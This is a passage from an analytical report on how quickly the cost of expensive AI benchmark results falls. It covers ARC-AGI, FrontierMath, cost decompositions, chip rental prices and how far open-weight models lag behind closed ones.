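Poetiq, a startup, had gained 23 points by spending 38 times as much on the same model. Its software had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran the program and sent errors back for correction. Within weeks GPT-5.2 Pro reached the same score for half the price, and eight months after Poetiq's result DeepSeek's model did better for 4 cents. The price fell about 390-fold from GPT-5.2 Pro to DeepSeek's model, this time in less than eight months and between two models with list prices.

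ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target for the offline contest of 85% on a hidden set of tasks within the Kaggle limits. Experts did not think the target was close to being met. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC Prize 2025*, January 2026) judged that engineering was now the limit on accuracy for this type of puzzle, but that reaching it cheaply still needed basic science and new ideas. Vahdati and colleagues took the 24% ceiling on offline systems as a sign that much of the progress elsewhere reflected spending.

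Eleven months later, four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The best commercial score at the time was GPT-6.2's 95.8% (ARC Prize, *Results*). A year earlier, the offline systems had trailed the best commercial systems by 30 points.

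One entrant's account suggests that many choices together, rather than a single new idea, closed the gap. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard using four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder started from an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, removed parts of it, stored the rest at three bits per parameter and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step revised their answers.

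The cost of a score near 85% fell at least 33-fold in the roughly ten months between Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% and the offline winners' results. This figure may understate the fall, because the commercial models faced tasks that may have leaked when earlier tests sent them through companies' servers, while the offline teams faced a fully hidden set. It may also overstate the fall, because the winning systems do little except solve these puzzles, and the organisers' limit of 42 cents covers only the running cost, not the months of design and training.

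Access changed more than price did. In February 2026, only Google's customers could get a score near 85%. Since December, anyone has been able to download the winning systems, because the competition requires them to be open source. The systems also run offline.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in full in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take. Models began near zero. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking at one point with 0.50%.

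In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,098, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI's own software managed the model's memory between moves, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. These totals cover all the test games, so they can't be compared directly with the per-task costs on earlier versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished, so $26,098 would have paid people to finish almost 1,500 games.

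On the earlier benchmarks, more reasoning cost more money, but Astra was cheapest to run at its highest reasoning setting. With ARC Prize's standard software, it cost $26,098 at that setting, $48,090 at medium, where it scored only 38.6%, and $49,791 with no reasoning. This is probably because a model that has understood a game finishes it in a few moves, while one that hasn't keeps playing, which adds to the cost. On tasks of this kind, a better model can cost less to run even if it reasons longer about each step.

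Three developments since September bear on how long this result will stay expensive.

OpenAI's cheaper models caught up within weeks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37% on 29 September, 27 days after Astra's result, and its list price per token is a fifth of Astra's. ARC Prize doesn't list the cost of that run, so the actual saving could be more or less than fivefold. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers a different test, the company's general index of ability. It found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks after Astra appeared, at about 15% of the cost per task.

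Other companies matched the score in about two months. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72% and GPT-6.2 had scored 100%. The small, cheap models scored far lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which got 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, got 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.82%.

No offline system has come near Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the December competition with 72.56%, and Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on one workstation graphics card. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, Frieder's run would have cost $45, about 580 times less than Astra's first result three months earlier. The two runs may not have covered the same games, and the offline systems used software built for the contest. Such software can change a score as much as the model does,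 as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed for one of its models. ARC Prize has yet to award its $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### FrontierMath

The ARC results are extreme. In a more ordinary case, Epoch AI compared two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high setting, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting.

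Token use fell 8.6-fold in eight months, but the cost fell only about 3-fold because GPT-5.2 was roughly three times as expensive per token. Token prices usually fall faster than the cost of a task, but here a token price index would have risen even though the task became cheaper.

A 3-fold fall in eight months is about 5-fold a year, at the lower end of the range Epoch AI gives for AI in general. OpenAI sold both models to the public, so the result was never scarce in the way o3-preview's was. Epoch AI picked these two points to illustrate an argument about falling costs, and two points cannot show whether the fall was steady. The longer record in TechSpot's account suggests it was not.

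### The Mathematical Olympiad

Some of the most famous results have no cost history. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Chollet and colleagues cite this as evidence of what reasoning models can do. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100%. The developers have not disclosed how much computing power they used.

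The lag formula can't be applied without a first cost, C0. If the first gold-medal system spent between $100 and $100,000 on each problem, and that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would take between 1.8 and 4.5 years to reach $1, a range too wide to be much use.

A forecaster could instead count the months from the first gold medal to the first downloadable model that does as well. This works only if the test stays the same, but the Olympiad sets new problems every year. A 2026 model that solves the 2025 problems may have been trained on their published solutions, and the 2026 problems could be easier or harder.

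### What fame does to the sample

These cases are not representative of expensive AI results in general, because all of them became famous, and several features that made them famous also affected how fast their cost fell.

Famous benchmarks like ARC attract more effort than obscure ones. In 2026, 8,466 teams sent 98,208 entries to the two ARC competitions, which paid out nearly $1 million together with a contest for papers. In 2025, four leading AI companies reported ARC scores in the documents accompanying their new models, so they had a commercial reason to do well. Some of this work lowers the cost of solving ARC puzzles and little else. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* quotes an observer who objected that Poetiq's method might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the system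 that produced it was general. An obscure capability that costs $4,560 a task, with no prize and no public ranking, will probably get cheaper more slowly.

The best-known results also tend to have extreme starting costs. People remember that o3-preview cost $4,560 a task and seldom remember its $26 figure, and starting from $4,560 makes the yearly fall in cost look 25 times as large. A company that wants a record has reason to keep adding attempts long after each one has stopped being worth its price. People then credit the next model with removing that spending.

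Three months after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, no downloadable system has matched it. If a study of how long such matches take includes only lags that have ended, it will leave out cases like this one, and its average will be too short. Statisticians call these unfinished lags censored and have standard methods that treat the three months as a minimum.

Missing costs also distort the sample, in a direction that is harder to guess. Vahdati and colleagues found that only 9 of 80 papers on ARC-AGI reported both a score and a cost. According to its notes, ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A price history built under that rule would start with o3-preview's small run, since the large one cost $456,000, and would show a much slower decline.

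A researcher could avoid most of these problems by fixing a rule before looking at what happened next. The rule might cover every benchmark that publishes costs, include every record that cost more than $100 a task when it was set, and follow each one to the present whether or not a cheap version has appeared. Epoch AI did something similar for token prices in 2025, but no equivalent exists for the cost of high-compute results. Until one does, the ARC cases are better evidence of how fast costs can fall than of how fast they usually fall. A 100-fold fall takes about 12 months at the 85-fold yearly rate of o3-preview's small run, and about 22 months at the cross-benchmark average of 13-fold.

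## Why do costs fall, and what could slow them?

How quickly a result becomes cheaper depends largely on what made it expensive. Most of the cost of o3-preview's record on ARC-AGI-1 came from repeated attempts, and a somewhat better model could succeed without nearly all of them. Other results are expensive because the task is long, and that cost is harder to remove.

The price of a task is the product of five numbers:

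price = A × L × W × P × M

Here A is the number of attempts, L is the number of tokens per attempt, W is the computing work per token, P is the seller's cost per unit of that work, and M is the markup (the price divided by the seller's cost). Because these factors multiply, modest improvements in several of them can produce a large fall in price. A result that takes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, costs $100. If a new model needs 10 attempts of 25,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens, the price drops to $1.25.

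### Attempts and tokens

A better model needs fewer attempts because each one is more likely to succeed. On long tasks, a small gain in reliability saves many attempts. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes in 36%, so it needs about a third as many. For o3-preview, cutting the attempts from 1,024 to 6 lowered the cost 170-fold and the score by 12 points, which later models regained.

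Better models also reach the same score with less reasoning. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. On FrontierMath, the reduction between two OpenAI models was almost ninefold in eight months. Developers sometimes shorten the reasoning on purpose. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

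### Computing work per token

The computation a model needs for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses. Distillation reduces this computation by transferring a skill to a model with fewer parameters. The developer runs a strong model many times on each problem, keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and trains the smaller model to imitate them. The developer pays for the expensive search once, and later users don't have to repeat it.

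DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and scored about 80% on the 2024 AIME problems. Smaller models trained on R1's answers scored about 70% with 14 billion parameters, 56% with 7 billion and 29% with 1.5 billion.

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and processes each token with only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, about 1/22 of the computation of an ordinary "dense" model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model of that size would be more capable. A server also has to keep all 284 billion parameters in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, mixtures of experts gave the best value at moderate and high accuracy on GPQA Diamond, while dense models gave the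 best value at the lowest accuracy and stopped improving at around 60% correct. They don't treat this as proof that the design caused the savings, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and better in other ways.

Companies that run models can also cut W with little or no change to what the model has learned. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory the parameters take up by three quarters and lets the chip fetch them faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than writing them one at a time. Google researchers introduced the method in 2022 and measured speedups of two to three times.

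Caching saves the results of reading a text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. It matters most for agents, which reread the whole history of a job at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each writes 100,000 tokens but rereads almost 5 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the writing costs $4 and the rereading about $40. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the usual price. At that rate, the rereading would cost about $4, and the whole job would cost about $8 instead of $44.

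A company can make most of these savings only once. It can't cut a model from 16 bits to 4 a second time, so a steady yearly fall in costs depends on a continuing supply of new methods.

### Chips and markups

New chips lower P by doing more work per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI that puts the improvement at about 30% a year.

Measures of raw arithmetic may understate recent progress for AI agents, since a chip serving a language model is often waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures don't include what buyers paid for the chips.

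The markup shrinks when competitors appear, as it probably did when DeepSeek-R1 undercut o1 on price. It can't fall indefinitely, because a seller that charges less than its costs eventually runs out of money.

### How much each cause contributes

Outsiders cannot observe AI companies' markups, so Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, where competition between sellers should keep prices close to the cost of running the models. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls among these models, the cause should be better technology rather than lower markups.

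They first estimated the yearly fall in price among open-weight models on the price-performance frontier. They then divided this by the improvement in hardware and attributed what was left to algorithms, which here broadly include distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. They also compared the open-weight rate with the rate for proprietary models and attributed the difference to competition. The table reconstructs the calculation from their published rates, which cover all frontier models and open-weight models, but not proprietary models alone.

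| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on the science questions and a little under half on the mathematics problems.

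The estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithms is uncertain, although the two columns agree. Its 90% confidence intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and from 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. It also applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed improvement in hardware.

The hardware adjustment is ambiguous as well. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which is right if the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. But according to its title, Rahman's estimate is that performance per dollar rises by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.5-fold.

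For support, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a slower rate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined the GPQA Diamond figure with three estimates of how fast the computing needed for training has fallen. The pooled rate was 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Training is different from answering questions, but Tadepalli used the training estimates only because the GPQA Diamond figure came from a small set of open models over a short period.

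The decomposition leaves out the drop in the number of attempts needed, a major cause of falling costs for results that depend on repeated attempts. Gundlach and colleagues priced a single run of each benchmark, so a model that succeeds on its first attempt and one that needs a hundred can look equally expensive per run. Savings from reducing A are additional to the rates in the table.

### What can happen before the next model

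Some of these mechanisms can lower the cost of a result as soon as the developer announces it, but others first require new training or new machines.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Lower markup | A decision by the seller, usually after a rival appears | 1.2- to 2.5-fold a year |
| Quantization, speculative decoding, caching | Engineering work on the existing model | A quarter of the memory; 2 to 3 times the speed; a tenth of the price for reread text |
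| Distillation | Training a smaller model on the expensive one's outputs | DeepSeek-R1: 10 points lost on AIME with 14 billion parameters |
| Better chips | A new chip generation | About 1.4-fold a year |
| Shorter reasoning | A better-trained model | About 3-fold between successive OpenAI models |
| Fewer attempts | A more reliable model | Up to 170-fold for o3-preview |
| Mixture of experts | A new model with this design | Up to 22 times less work per token for DeepSeek V4 Flash |

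Engineering methods may save little on a new result, because big developers already use them when they release a model. They matter more when a developer demonstrates a research system it has never prepared for sale. For such a system, the largest savings usually have to come from the next model, which is why costs often fall in steps.

### Do longer answers keep costs high?

Ord thinks the recent gains in AI come with a cost that doesn't go away. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its starting point. For each benchmark, Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate the model's score at the older model's token count. Any advantage over Sonnet 3.5 at that length comes from training,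 and the rest comes from thinking for longer.

| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the older model's, and users pay for the extra length every time. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier attributed about half the gain to training. Ord's figure is lower partly because the new model wrote twice as much as the old one even with its reasoning switched off.

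The result covers one pair of models from one company. The mathematics figure is probably too high, because the older model scored close to zero, where a straight line fits badly. Ord says training still accounts for the smaller share under any reasonable curve.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply, agrees that models improve largely by giving longer answers, but he argues that the extra cost doesn't last because the cost of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Ord's cost figures for AI agents covered models that were the best available at release, so they don't measure how cheap the same work later became.

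The evidence on past results favours Denain. o3-preview's puzzle scores got cheaper faster than other results, when they should have got cheaper more slowly if capabilities that rely on long answers stayed expensive. The best scores on GPQA Diamond, many of which come from reasoning models, also got cheaper faster than low ones. Both are benchmark results, however, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

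Ord's argument is stronger as a forecast. By Ord's estimate, ten times more reinforcement learning cuts the tokens needed for a given score by about two thirds. Such increases were cheap at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training costs. A tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for its initial training. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

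If developers stop scaling up this kind of training, one of the things making answers shorter will stop. Suppose, for illustration, that it had been cutting costs threefold a year, out of a total decline of 13-fold a year. Without it, costs would fall 4.3-fold a year, and a 100-fold fall would take about 38 months instead of 22. The true effect is probably smaller, because developers can also improve how they train. Denain cites an experiment in which a newer training method gained more than twice as much from extra computing as a common older one, though at a far smaller scale than o1's.

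In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that gains from every kind of compute scaling are limited in time because they need exponentially growing inputs. Ord expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, not in 2026. Costs were still falling fast in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Sol matched an eleven-week-old model at 15% of its cost per task, but the forecast can't be tested until 2027.

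### Long tasks and brute force

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Ord's argument doesn't distinguish between two reasons a bill might grow. A model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, which would also take a person longer, or it may use more tokens on a job of the same size, for instance by trying a thousand answers to a puzzle that a person solves in minutes. Greenblatt proposed dividing the model's cost by what a person would charge for the same job. If that ratio stays constant as the bill grows, the model is doing more work, but if it rises, the model is substituting brute force for ability.

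Judged against the cost of human work, o3-preview's large run was brute force, since it cost $4,560 a puzzle when ARC Prize paid people about $5. In METR's tests of AI agents, by contrast, Ord roughly estimates that GPT-5 cost $13 per hour of equivalent human work on 45-minute tasks, about a tenth of an engineer's hourly wage.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this second kind, with models doing longer jobs at a similar fraction of human cost. His charts illustrated this with invented numbers, and Ord's estimates support it only partly. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as a human engineer. A job 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much, so a model near the limit of its ability starts to use brute force on long tasks too.

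The lag depends heavily on whether the cost comes from many attempts or from one long job. For example, two results might each cost $4,560, one from 1,024 attempts at a short puzzle and the other from a single attempt at a huge programming job. If a new model needs only 6 attempts at the puzzle and tokens become five times cheaper, the puzzle will cost about $5 and the programming job $912. But the programming job may have replaced $20,000 of an engineer's time, so an employer would have bought it at the original price. Long jobs may cost less than human work from the start, even though their price falls slowly, while brute-forced results tend to start far above the human price and fall quickly.

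### Small models and long jobs

Denain suggests that below some number of parameters a model is too small for strong general ability, however well developers distil into it, and notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle. If there is such a minimum size, W can't fall indefinitely. Once developers reached the smallest model that could do a job in the fewest possible tokens, only cheaper chips would lower the cost further. If chips made computation 1.4 times cheaper each year, a 100-fold fall in cost would take 13 to 14 years.

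There are signs of such a limit, but nobody has located it. DeepSeek's distilled models lost accuracy steadily as they shrank. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles but scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3's games. But Frieder's contest system did well on those games with one workstation graphics card. This doesn't contradict Denain's suggestion, which concerns general ability, but a particular skill may run on much smaller hardware than the general model that first showed it needed. Small models have also kept improving, so a limit estimated from 2026 models would probably be too high.

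There is also a limit to how far the number of tokens can fall. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token, if the model did all the reasoning internally. But writing a 10,000-line program takes at least as many tokens as the program contains, perhaps 100,000, which would cost $4 at Fable 5.2's price. Agents also have to read files, run tests and respond to what they find. In the earlier example of an agent with cached history, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 triples the cost, from $8 to $24, because the agent rereads a longer history. Developers can reduce this cost by having the agent summarise its history as it goes.

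Even if a task needs a minimum number of tokens, the price per token can still fall. Epoch AI adds that models are getting better at reasoning within a single token, so the minimum may fall too, although this may require larger models that use more computation per token.

### Chips, memory and power in 2026

Hardware has usually pushed costs down, but in 2026 older chips became more expensive to rent. On Nvidia's 17 November earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia had already started shipping chips two generations newer.

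| Chip | Date in 2026 | Rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| H100 | Mid-October | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rates |
| B200 | 28 November | $9.52 | Implied rental price |
| B300 | 28 November | $10.85 | Implied rental price |

The H100 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the others from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two measures of the same chip's rental price in the same week differ by almost 30%, so comparing chips across different measures is unreliable.

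Token prices fell over the same months. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the usage-weighted average price dropped 39% in one month, while spending rose 8% and chip rents went up. This average falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes, so it overstates how much prices fell for models of the same quality.

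Chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions because the cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. At $2.74 an hour and 5 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost about 55 cents. If the rent doubles but a smaller model and better software quadruple the output, the cost per token halves.

Demand may keep rents high for some time. In June, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Memory is a particular worry because some methods that reduce computation use a lot of memory. Mixture-of-experts models must keep idle parameters loaded, and caches must hold the text that agents reread. By August, Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops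 $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

New chips should bring some relief. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to work in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia plans further generations for 2027 and 2028.

Electricity affects costs mainly by limiting how many data centres companies can open, because a company that can't get a grid connection can't run its chips, however much it pays. The price of power matters less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the building and its equipment last five years, construction comes to $7.6 billion a year, and doubling every running cost, including power, would raise the total annual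 cost by only about 11%.

A computing shortage would delay cheap AI much more if it kept raising costs than if it raised them once. If the cost of computing doubled once and stayed there, a capability whose cost falls 13-fold a year would reach any given price only about three months later, and one whose cost falls 5-fold a year about five months later. If the cost of computing doubled every year, a 100-fold fall would take 30 months instead of 22 for the first capability, and 60 months instead of 34 for the second.

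### The supply of new ideas

Better algorithms lower costs more than chips do, so a shortage of new ideas could slow the decline more than a shortage of hardware. Tadepalli estimates that the number of researchers at leading AI companies has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, while AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Each doubling of total research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times more efficient.

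If that relationship holds, slowing the growth of research effort from 2.4-fold to about 1.5-fold a year would eventually slow efficiency gains to about 1.6-fold a year. No company can multiply its staff by 2.4 every year for long, so costs can keep falling at their recent pace only if each researcher gets more done. AI systems already do part of the research.

Tadepalli asks whether AI could take over enough research work for progress to speed up with no additional people or chips. This happened in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. In 80% of them, efficiency, meaning how much useful work each unit of computing does, took longer to reach the required level than the range of research tasks AI can perform.

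## When does a cheap capability become widespread?

Falling costs make a capability affordable, but people can't use it until a company sells it, gives it away or publishes a model that has it. Even then, they may not use it. The table separates these steps. A closed model is available only through a company's service, and the frontier is the best model on sale at a given date.

| Step | What it requires | Delay |
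|---|---|---|
| Sale through a company's service | The developer releases the model and has enough chips to run it | From none to several months after the first demonstration |
| Free access | A company chooses to pay for each answer | Depends on company policy |
| Open-weight release | A developer publishes an equally good model | About 3 to 8 months behind the closed frontier |
| Home computer | An equally good model fits on one consumer graphics card | About 6 to 12 months behind the frontier |
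| Actual use | People find work for it and change how they do that work | No comparable figure |

The delays for open-weight and home use start on the day a closed model went on sale, so they leave out any earlier period when only the developer had it. For o3, that period lasted at least four months, about as long as the open-weight delay.

A model on sale may still be hard to get. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights ten days after the launch, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

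Free access depends on the cost of each answer. If a million people each ask one free question a day, the company pays $3.65 million a year at 1 cent a question and $3.65 billion at $10 a question. A capability that needs millions of tokens per task will therefore probably stay behind a paywall long after employers find it cheap.

### The open-weight lag in 2026

Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

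Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also publish estimates of the lag. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months, based on external data. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that newer Chinese model similar in capability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

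The most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
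|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| UK AISI | External data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

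These figures show no clear trend because the method changes from row to row. Even the drop in CAISI's figure from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in its tests. The May evaluation gave a fifth of its weight to abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model trailed badly, and the July evaluation left that subject out.

### What counts as matching

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag uses a generous definition of a match. Epoch recalculated its index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

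The choice of rule matters because the scores are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on the index in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The interval around each score is more than ten points wide, so the two models could count as equal under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

The gap in points suggests that the stricter figure is more accurate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

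The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Suppose a better open-weight model arrives every 120 days, each 64 days behind on release. A capability that one model just misses becomes downloadable with the next, 184 days after its first sale. The average wait is 124 days, almost twice the lag on release day. A forecast of when a particular capability will become downloadable needs this average, not the lag on release day.

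The answer can depend on the choice of test, as it did for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a ranking by the evaluator Arena, at 40% lower cost. Raschka's index put K3 95 days behind the frontier at release. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed it was six months behind, partly because its published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than rival models do in similar tests.

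### Why the lag is longer on hard and new tasks

Easy tests hide differences in ability. CAISI estimates the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ, from a large table of successes and failures, assuming that

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any task. Where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a difference of 43 points. Where DeepSeek's model succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, and the difference shrinks to less than 5 points.

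CAISI's results fit this pattern, but they also suggest another cause.

| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held back | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held back | 44% | 78% |

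The two models were only 7 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, although neither was near the top. The differences were much larger on tasks that developers could not have practised on. The same pattern holds for GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek's model, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

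The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, across 17 benchmarks in total. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models probably tune them harder for public benchmarks. If so, open-weight models reach a given score on a public benchmark some months before they gain the ability that the score is meant to measure.

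Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also scored 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% on a public set of difficult security puzzles. Task length probably contributes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a longer lag on extended simulated attacks than on short tasks, and a model slightly less reliable at each step falls far behind over many steps. Other developers also have less time to catch up on new kinds of task. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

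High-compute results tend to be hard and new, so the 8-to-10-month lag seen on private benchmarks is a better guide to them than the average lags of 3 or 4 months.

### Running a model at home

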